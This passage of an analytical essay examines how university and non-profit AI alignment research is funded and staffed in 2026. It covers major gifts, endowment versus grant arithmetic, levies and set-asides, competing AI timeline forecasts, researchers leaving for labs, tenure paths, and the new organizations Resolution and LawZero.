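The year's largest gift came from the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who gave Carnegie Mellon University $3 billion in September. According to Higher Ed Dive (2026), $500 million will support the School of Computer Science, $500 million is flexible money for the university's priorities in Pittsburgh, and $2 billion will launch a campus in Miami. Carnegie Mellon University's *$500M Gift Will Fuel Next Era of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon* (2026) describes the computer science money as a way to address "emerging global challenges," which could include alignment or almost anything else.

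The Miami campus will start with four areas, which Carnegie Mellon University lists as health and biology, national security, energy and climate, and advanced manufacturing. AI safety isn't one of them. The campus should have nearly 300 faculty members, so the gift comes to almost $7 million for each, though much of it will presumably go into buildings.

The University of Southern California (USC) received $200 million from the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife, Mary. According to USC Today's *Mark and Mary Stevens* (2026), the money will help recruit AI researchers and speed up discoveries in health, security, business and the arts. Stevens sits on the board of NVIDIA, which sells chips to the frontier labs. *Mark and Mary Stevens give $200M for AI research across USC* (Medzerian, 2026) describes an existing USC institute on ethics and trust in computing, but neither article mentions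 reserving any of the gift for that institute or for alignment.

Chicago's gift is closest in form to what an alignment group would need. The $50 million opens a drive to raise nearly $200 million for 20 scholars, some with joint appointments in computer science, mathematics or statistics, according to the University of Chicago's *$50 million gift to advance UChicago research and support faculty in AI*. That is almost $10 million per scholar, twice the price of the chairs in Chicago's earlier campaign, though part of it will go to related research and teaching. The scholars will use computational methods in their own disciplines, which could range from medicine to the arts. In its wider fundraising campaign, the university promises attention to the "ethical, legal, and societal implications" of new technology, but it hasn't set aside any of the 20 posts for alignment.

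Two smaller gifts help show what a department or a chair costs. In November, Caltech (2026) named its existing department of computing and mathematical sciences after a couple who committed $67.5 million. At Georgetown, a computer science chair in AI, focused on technology and ethics, came with $13.7 million, according to the student newspaper The Hoya.

| Gift | Amount | Yearly payout at 4.5%, if all invested | Stated purpose |
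|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon, computer science | $500 million | $22.5 million | The whole school |
| USC | $200 million | $9 million | AI in health, security, business and the arts |
| Caltech | $67.5 million | $3 million | An existing department |
| Chicago | $50 million | $2.3 million | First part of the money for 20 scholars |
| Georgetown | $13.7 million | $617,000 | One chair in AI |

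Georgetown's chair could fund a professor and a few assistants, so it comes closest to a small permanent research group. But its holder might study privacy or bias instead of alignment.

Higher Ed Dive lists 17 universities and colleges that received gifts of $100 million or more in 2026, and none of those gifts was described as being for AI safety. The list includes four business schools, a veterinary school and a new engineering college. American endowments received nearly $14 billion in new gifts in the year to June 2025, about 90 times what Russell's center would have needed at 2016 prices. Money is available, but too few donors care about alignment and too few deans ask for gifts to fund it. One percent of Carnegie Mellon's computer science gift would pay for a chair at Chicago's price, and the dean may not need the donor's permission to spend it that way.

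### Income that has to be renewed

Most centers depend on funding that has to be renewed. When Russell planned his center in 2016, he had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, $280,000 from the Defense Department's research agency, and a share of a Cambridge grant. Most of this was already committed. He had also applied for one of NSF's large Expedition grants, worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Even if he had won it, it would have paid for at most a seventh of a full-sized center, and he would have had to replace it after a decade.

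Fixed-term national centers get more money, but their funding is designed to end. They work best for a university that uses the grant period to raise permanent funds. This is difficult because a center most needs to fundraise when it is busiest with research.

A set-aside avoids some of this, because a rule supplies the money each year. The genome project's ethics program has lasted for decades on a 5 percent share. The same share of a $140 million annual public AI budget would provide $7 million a year. NSF's new $100 million program for regional computing hubs would yield $5 million in total, so a set-aside needs to draw on a big, lasting program.

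A set-aside could also reserve computing time. Five percent of the chips in Britain's machine at Bristol would be about 270 GPUs, far more than most academic groups can use now. Chips are hard to endow because they age, but the government would replace this machine when it did. The weak point is the definition, because an agency can meet a rule that reserves money for "AI safety" by relabeling work on bots or cybersecurity that it was going to fund anyway.

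Governments could instead charge the developers. If a leading model costs $500 million to develop, a 1 percent levy on development costs would raise $5 million. Unlike an endowment, the levy would grow with the cost of the models, so it suits paying for compute particularly well. Payment would be compulsory, so a lab couldn't stop paying because a paper embarrassed it.

A levy on AI development gives alignment researchers a financial interest in more development. If they concluded that labs should stop training larger models and governments agreed, the researchers' income would fall. A flat fee for each large developer would weaken that incentive, but it wouldn't rise with costs. Either way, developers could lobby to cut the levy, or the legislature could spend the money on something else. A law that sends the money to an independent research council would help with both problems, though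 the legislature could later amend it.

Legislatures vote on state appropriations, usually every year or two, and tend to cut university funding in a recession. A center with its own budget line is safer than one that requests a special grant each time, but legislators can also single it out for cuts more easily.

Teaching income is steadier. If a university credits a unit with $1,000 for each student who takes one of its courses, about 275 students a year would pay for a full professor. A required course in a large computer science program could easily enroll that many. The professor would have to teach them, though, so this money buys less research than the same sum from an endowment. Tuition income can also shrink. Hollingsworth (2026), in *Hedge fund CEO Ken Griffin gives record $3B to Carnegie Mellon*, reports that international enrollment is dropping and fewer students are finishing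 high school in many states, while universities' costs are rising.

Combining these sources is safer if they fail at different times. A cut in public research funding needn't affect tuition, but a deep recession could reduce appropriations, endowment payouts and gifts together.

### Do the obvious methods work?

Muehlhauser looked for general lessons in funders' past efforts to build many different fields. He found that funders had tried most of the obvious methods and that these often work. For academic fields, the methods include workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships, centers and calls for proposals. Beyond that, the fields varied enormously in who paid for them, and some owed much of their growth to events that no funder controlled.

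Geriatrics, the medical care of old people, is Muehlhauser's most typical case. From the early 1980s, the John A. Hartford Foundation concentrated almost entirely on it. By 2012, the foundation had made 560 grants worth $451 million, or roughly $15 million a year for three decades. It paid for centers, doctoral students, training and new curricula. It also worked with its grantees to get questions on geriatrics into medical licensing exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. Some projects disappointed, but Muehlhauser has little doubt that the field would have grown much more slowly without the foundation. A single long-term funder did much of what an endowment does, and could still stop paying for projects that failed.

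Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, was far cheaper. Muehlhauser's account of the field draws on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles. Henry Manne, a law professor, ran economics courses for other law professors and for judges, and by 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. He also raised money for fellowships that put economists through law school, and 16 of the 33 fellows got academic jobs. The Olin Foundation then paid for programs at elite law schools, which pressured rival schools to open their own. Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989, which in today's money is about the price of Georgetown's one chair.

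Alignment probably can't copy this as cheaply. The law schools already employed the professors, who needed no special equipment, and the new field had many easy discoveries to make. One of its scholars recalled going from an idea to an accepted article in four days.

Muehlhauser's method also tends to favor successful fields, because he chose cases that resembled the young field of AI risk or had good histories available, and people write more histories of fields that succeed. Suppose funders paid for centers and fellowships in 100 young fields and ten flourished. Someone who read only those ten fields' histories would find centers and fellowships every time, and could easily overestimate how much they helped. Muehlhauser did include two fields that stayed small, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, but we can't estimate a failure rate from two failures. He also says that his shorter case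 studies are even more likely to be mistaken than the one on bioethics.

The findings influenced grants. When Open Philanthropy funded Russell's center, one reason it gave was its impression that new academic centers were "a very common part of successful philanthropic efforts" to build fields. Centers may be just as common in unsuccessful efforts. A fairer test would be to list the young fields that foundations supported in, say, the 1970s, regardless of how they turned out, and compare those that got centers with those that got only grants.

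### Forever, or the next twenty years?

Open Philanthropy's first grant to Russell's center provided about $1.1 million a year for five years. The same total, invested as an endowment with a 4.5 percent payout, would have provided about $250,000 a year and taken 22 years to pay out what the grant provided in five. That would have been enough to pay a professor in perpetuity, but not a group of researchers.

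The difference between funding a home permanently and funding it for a fixed term shrinks as the term gets longer. If investments earn 4.5 percent more than inflation, $156 million can provide $7 million a year forever, about $12 million a year for 20 years, or almost $20 million a year for ten. Providing $7 million a year for only 20 years takes about $91 million, so more than 40 percent of the permanent endowment pays for the years after that.

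Funders who expect very capable AI soon have a strong reason to spend now, since research that arrives after the important decisions is worth much less. Those who expect a slower transition, or think that checking AI companies will be a permanent job like auditing banks, have more reason to create an endowment. A funder who isn't sure could spend some of the money now and endow the rest.

The other argument against endowment is that a permanent unit can outlive its purpose. The conservative legal movement shows why funders like having the option to stop funding. Its first public-interest law firms had close ties to local businesses, which dropped their free-market principles whenever a government favor suited them. In 1980, a report for one of the movement's foundations criticized almost the whole network. Funders moved their money to new organizations, which did much better in court. If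 funders had endowed the first firms, those firms could have ignored the report.

Alignment is at least as likely to change. Language models might be replaced by another kind of system, or a method that now looks central might prove useless. A chair in "the interpretability of language models" could be embarrassingly outdated by 2045. A broader title, such as "the safety and control of advanced AI", would probably age better, but it would let a future dean fill the chair with someone who studies self-driving cars.

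The donor can reduce both risks in the gift agreement. The agreement could, for instance, keep the subject fairly broad, require an outside panel of alignment researchers to approve each new holder, and let the university redirect the money after 25 years if the panel agrees that the problem has been solved or become hopeless. The panel's members would have some interest in finding the problem still unsolved, so the donor might want to include a few people from other fields.

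A donor with $100 million could combine the two approaches. About $61 million would endow ten full professors. The remaining $39 million, spent over ten years, would give them almost $5 million a year for students, engineers and chips in the years when their work may matter most. After that, the professors would have to raise money for everything except their own salaries.

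## Can universities move fast enough and keep their researchers?

A student who starts a doctorate in the fall of 2027 will probably finish in about 2032, and an assistant professor who starts then will get a tenure decision in about 2033. Some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers at about the time these two start. Even if that forecast is wrong, the frontier labs want many of the same people as universities do and can pay them far more.

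### If AI overtakes the researchers in 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines on November 10, 2026, five weeks after many American universities had begun their hiring season. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

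Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They then extended several trends, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

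If they are right, a new department would be close to useless for the systems that matter most, because it would make its first hires in 2028 and produce its first doctorates in 2033. A dean would do more good by freeing three tenured professors from teaching this year. University groups may also fall behind before the end of 2027, because the labs' own researchers already have more help from AI. Chandar and Frazier point out that the AI agents of OpenAI's median researcher do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labor, using models months ahead of the public ones.

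The forecasts have moved a lot in one year, though. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the authors' scenario. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November update, even his model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup as large as 1.7-fold by November. A university can't redesign a department after every revision, but most of the year's revisions were toward earlier dates, so their size isn't very reassuring.

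On the same day in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a different view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They also expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology and so set the pace of its effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers found a faster way to test drugs.

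They also doubt that AI is close to doing research by itself. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended ones, and research requires both. They had frontier agents write papers on open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. How soon AI can do research by itself is probably the main crux between the two groups, and neither has decisive evidence. METR's estimate covers one company and has a wide range, while the rejected papers show only what the agents could do with the tools they had at the time.

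If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a university that opens an alignment group in 2028 has plenty of time to be useful. Hospitals, courts and government agencies would still be adopting AI in the 2030s and would need people who can tell them whether a system does what its maker promises. But they consider alignment only one of several defenses and think society's resilience is the most neglected, so a dean who agreed with them might build something broader than an alignment group. They call existing institutions a source of stability that needs serious reform, but they are starting a non-profit for their own research.

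Slow institutions could matter even if the short forecast is right. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If governments took that advice, they would need independent people to check AI systems for years, and universities could train them during the pause.

A university that is unsure which forecast to believe could appoint an experienced researcher directly to a tenured post. With no doctorate to complete and no six-year wait for tenure, the researcher could start in 2027 and stay for decades, but the university would have to compete with the labs to hire them.

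### Who leaves, and for how much

The best data on whether universities keep their researchers come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked publications to U.S. Census Bureau employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary, 68 percent of them worked in industry by 2019, up from 48 percent in 2001. Pay in the top 1 percent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 at universities, in 2015 dollars. The institute doesn't give the threshold for the top 1 percent.

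Universities can't match that. Covering a gap of $1.5 million a year for one person would take an endowment of about $33 million at a 4.5 percent payout. The usual gap is more manageable. Researchers who moved permanently to industry earned 63 percent more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. At the median salary for a full professor of computing at a top research university, that difference is about $133,000 a year, which would take an endowment of roughly $3 million to cover.

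These records cover about two decades from 2001, so they don't include the latest pay offers. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026). That would endow about 40 professorships. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) describes companies offering executive-level pay to new graduates, some with no professional experience. The professors Fortune interviewed at four universities disagreed about whether this was a brain drain.

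The move also changes what researchers produce. On average, those who left for industry wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year and took out more than six times as many patents. For alignment, fewer papers are a loss even if the researcher works on safety at the lab, because others can't check or build on unpublished work.

Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave universities as older ones, according to the same study as reported in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. The article also cites Stanford's AI Index on new AI doctorates. In 2011, about 41 percent went into industry and about 42 percent into academia, but by 2022 the shares were 71 percent and 20 percent. An alignment department would need these young researchers and new graduates to have experienced professors in the 2050s.

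Labs now recruit well beyond computer science. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto announced he was joining OpenAI's safety division minutes after winning mathematics' most prestigious award. Between May and late July 2026, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia to study AI's effect on jobs. Universities have done much of their alignment research by drawing in mathematicians, economists and statisticians, so they may lose some of the researchers they have only just brought into the field.

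Some evidence suggests that relatively few professors leave for industry. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 211 AI professors who left North American universities for industry from 2004 to 2018, or about 14 a year. Of these, 149 took industry jobs and 62 founded startups, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*. In computing as a whole, only 7.5 percent of the professors and other staff that departments lost in 2025 went to industry, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. Far more retired or took a post at another university. Among departments that reported their losses, the median was two people, which suggests very roughly one departure to industry a year for every seven departments.

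That average may hide a lot, because it covers every kind of computer scientist and probably doesn't count professors on leave at a lab as losses. Universities may also lose people before they arrive. Departments filled 78 percent of the assistant professorships they advertised in 2025 but only 57 percent of the associate professorships. The most common reason a post of any kind stayed empty was that candidates had turned down an offer. Some of those candidates will have chosen another university. Still, an alignment group that had to start quickly would most want mid-career researchers, and they seem to be the hardest to hire.

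### Leave and second jobs

Unpaid leave lets a professor try working at a frontier lab without giving up tenure. The university usually holds the post open for a year or two, and the department can spend the saved salary on a temporary teacher. If the professor comes back, students gain a supervisor who knows how frontier research works.

Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues who went to AI labs on leave to stay there, because it is hard to return to graduate students with very little equipment after using a company's resources. He told The Information this in July 2026, according to the Chinese financial journalist 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Older data fit his guess fairly well. In Akcigit and colleagues' study, about 70 percent of the researchers who left universities were still at companies five years later, though many had presumably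 resigned and had no post to return to.

Leave is also harder on a small group. A department of 50 professors can easily lend two to a lab, but an alignment group of three that lends one loses a third of its supervisors and can't replace that person while the university holds the post for their return. A sensible agreement would limit the leave to two years, name a second supervisor for each doctoral student before the professor leaves, and let the university fill the post permanently if the professor doesn't return.

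Professors can stay on campus while working part-time for a lab. Many American universities let them consult for about one day a week, and some allow more outside work, for example by halving both teaching and salary. AI academics already earn a growing share of their income from second jobs, according to the Becker Friedman Institute. This income could close much of the ordinary pay gap at no cost to the university, but any second job at a lab creates a conflict of interest.

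More pay wouldn't keep everyone. When Anca Dragan of Berkeley joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed its data, computing power and budget for frontier safety research, according to 爱范儿. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, says computing power and data also attract her professors to AI companies, as does the prospect of shares in a company about to go public. Two of her professors are away this year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). A guaranteed budget for chips and engineers may therefore keep an alignment professor longer than a raise of the same size.

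### What earns tenure

To decide on tenure, a department asks senior scholars at other universities to assess the candidate's research. Its tenured professors consider these assessments along with the candidate's teaching, service and grants, then vote. A candidate in alignment needs enough outside reviewers who know the work and whose opinion the department respects. Such reviewers were hard to find when only a handful of professors studied alignment.

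It has become easier to make the case for experimental safety research in a computer science department, now that the main machine-learning conferences publish around a thousand safety papers a year. The case is still harder to make for slow theoretical work, especially if the results appear on a forum.

Grants matter too. They pay for students, and in Allen and Taufer's experience, universities often treat winning them as a sign of excellent research. The National Science Foundation funded 19 percent of proposals in fiscal 2025, down from 26 percent. If each proposal had an independent chance at those rates, an assistant professor would now have to write four proposals instead of three for a better than even chance of winning a grant. Allen and Taufer worry that people in this position will study what is fundable instead of what they think is most important.

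Hiring has improved in at least one discipline outside computer science. The market for humanities scholars is bleak, but *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) reports that demand for philosophers of AI is "exploding." This could help conceptual alignment researchers, but only a handful of people specialize in the subject, and a philosopher of AI may well study consciousness or knowledge rather than alignment.

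Researchers also often take a postdoctoral post before becoming professors, which lengthens the path to tenure. In 2025, 38 percent of new assistant professors of computing came from recent postdoctoral posts and only 17 percent straight from a doctorate. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 and spends two years as a postdoctoral researcher would get tenure in about 2040. Universities can't shorten the path much without lowering their standards, but they can give good postdoctoral researchers five-year contracts or let a strong candidate apply for tenure early.

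### Students who can't find a supervisor

At some universities, student interest in AI safety exceeds the supply of professors. Georgia Tech's student-run AI Safety Initiative accepted more than 150 people into its introductory courses in the 2025-26 academic year. The group reports that more than 15 of its members have found paid fellowships or full-time jobs since its previous update. Their destinations include METR, Anthropic's fellowship, Meta's alignment team and research training programs such as MATS. None of the listed destinations is a doctoral program, but the group was counting jobs and fellowships and may have left doctorates out.

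Graduates of the group's introductory course have no obvious next step, because most aren't yet good enough for a competitive fellowship and few Georgia Tech professors work on AI safety. The organizers tried supervising research themselves, but they expect only two of six projects to produce something publishable, and both took much longer than planned. Their intensive self-study groups were no more successful, and only two of about 40 participants still work with them.

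Students are poor substitutes for professors, since most leave after a few years and have their own degrees to finish, but they turned out to be rather good at recruiting them. The student organizers met about eight professors they hadn't known before and got verbal promises from at least six to contribute to a research center on AI safety. The dean of computing then told them to go ahead. These promises don't provide money for salaries, but recruiting this way is a cheap start, and a university unsure whether there is demand for alignment research could begin by asking its own student group.

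Researchers have made opposite choices about where to work. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment at a non-profit. Chandar and Frazier, who study AI's effects on society rather than alignment, turned the labs down because they feared that expertise was becoming concentrated in what they call the "Silicon Tower." Their reason applies at least as strongly to alignment. If everyone who understands frontier models works for a company that sells them, legislatures can't get an independent opinion, and the next generation of students can't learn from anyone outside those companies.

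### Resolution and LawZero

Murfet is now a co-founder of Resolution, the largest attempt so far to do alignment research outside both universities and labs. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, leads it. Other founders came from the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, the non-profit where Murfet was head of research. Resolution launched in June 2026 and will be based mainly in Berkeley.

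In July, Resolution received a $160 million commitment from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it the funder's "biggest AI technical safety grant yet," according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of this, $108 million is unconditional, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the group needs. The full commitment is about nine times what Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI had received from the same funder by 2022.

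Resolution also secured its funding quickly. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the time from the first conversation to a confirmed grant at six weeks. A university can take longer than that to agree on the wording of a job advertisement. Resolution pays well above academic and non-profit salaries, though it won't match the shares that labs give their staff. It can also hire engineers without having to convince a faculty that their work counts as scholarship.

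Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its plan depends on using AI to do much of the research, and mathematical theory to check whether apparent progress is real. The founders think this will be easier for one big organization than for several small ones, because a big one can afford the security that labs may demand before sharing their best models. They also expect people with different ideas to learn more from each other by working in one building than by comparing notes every six months.

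The founders considered joining a lab but decided against it for two reasons. "We might need to yell," they write, if they find that alignment is harder than people hope, and it is easier to be loud from outside. They also think that safety research at the labs has narrowed to too few approaches. Both reasons would support working at a university equally well, but universities move more slowly, and the founders believe that superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

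Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers rather than people who still need a lot of mentoring, so it gives up training students almost completely. Its founders admit that they may be competing with other new organizations for the same few senior people, and that their plan could reduce opportunities for younger researchers. They say they would regret that, because healthy sciences have depended on contact between generations, and they are asking for ideas about posts for younger researchers. A university could offer such posts. Doctoral students at Berkeley, for instance, could have one supervisor in their department and another at Resolution, if both institutions agreed on who owns the work and what the students may publish.

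Resolution also gives up tenure and, for now, any protection against losing its only funder. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, including compute, the unconditional $108 million would last a little over five years with 40 people and less than three with 80. As an endowment with a 4.5 percent payout, the same sum would yield almost $4.9 million a year, enough for about 25 people at university salaries and no compute. Resolution has clearly chosen to do as much as possible soon. It hopes to raise much more from several sources once it has results, but a researcher who left a tenured post to join is betting either on that or on the problem being settled, one way or the other, before the money runs out.

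LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, focuses more narrowly on one system, Scientist AI. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the system is meant to check hypotheses and also to track where web data came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate fact from opinion. Work like this suits a permanent team of engineers better than a series of doctoral students, who each need a separate thesis and leave when they finish it.

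A single project makes it easier to know whom to hire and what to build next, but if Scientist AI doesn't work, LawZero will have to find another purpose or close. LawZero also depends for much of its standing on Bengio, one of the most respected scientists in the field. The Hastings Center outlived its founder, but LawZero and Resolution are too new for anyone to know whether they would.
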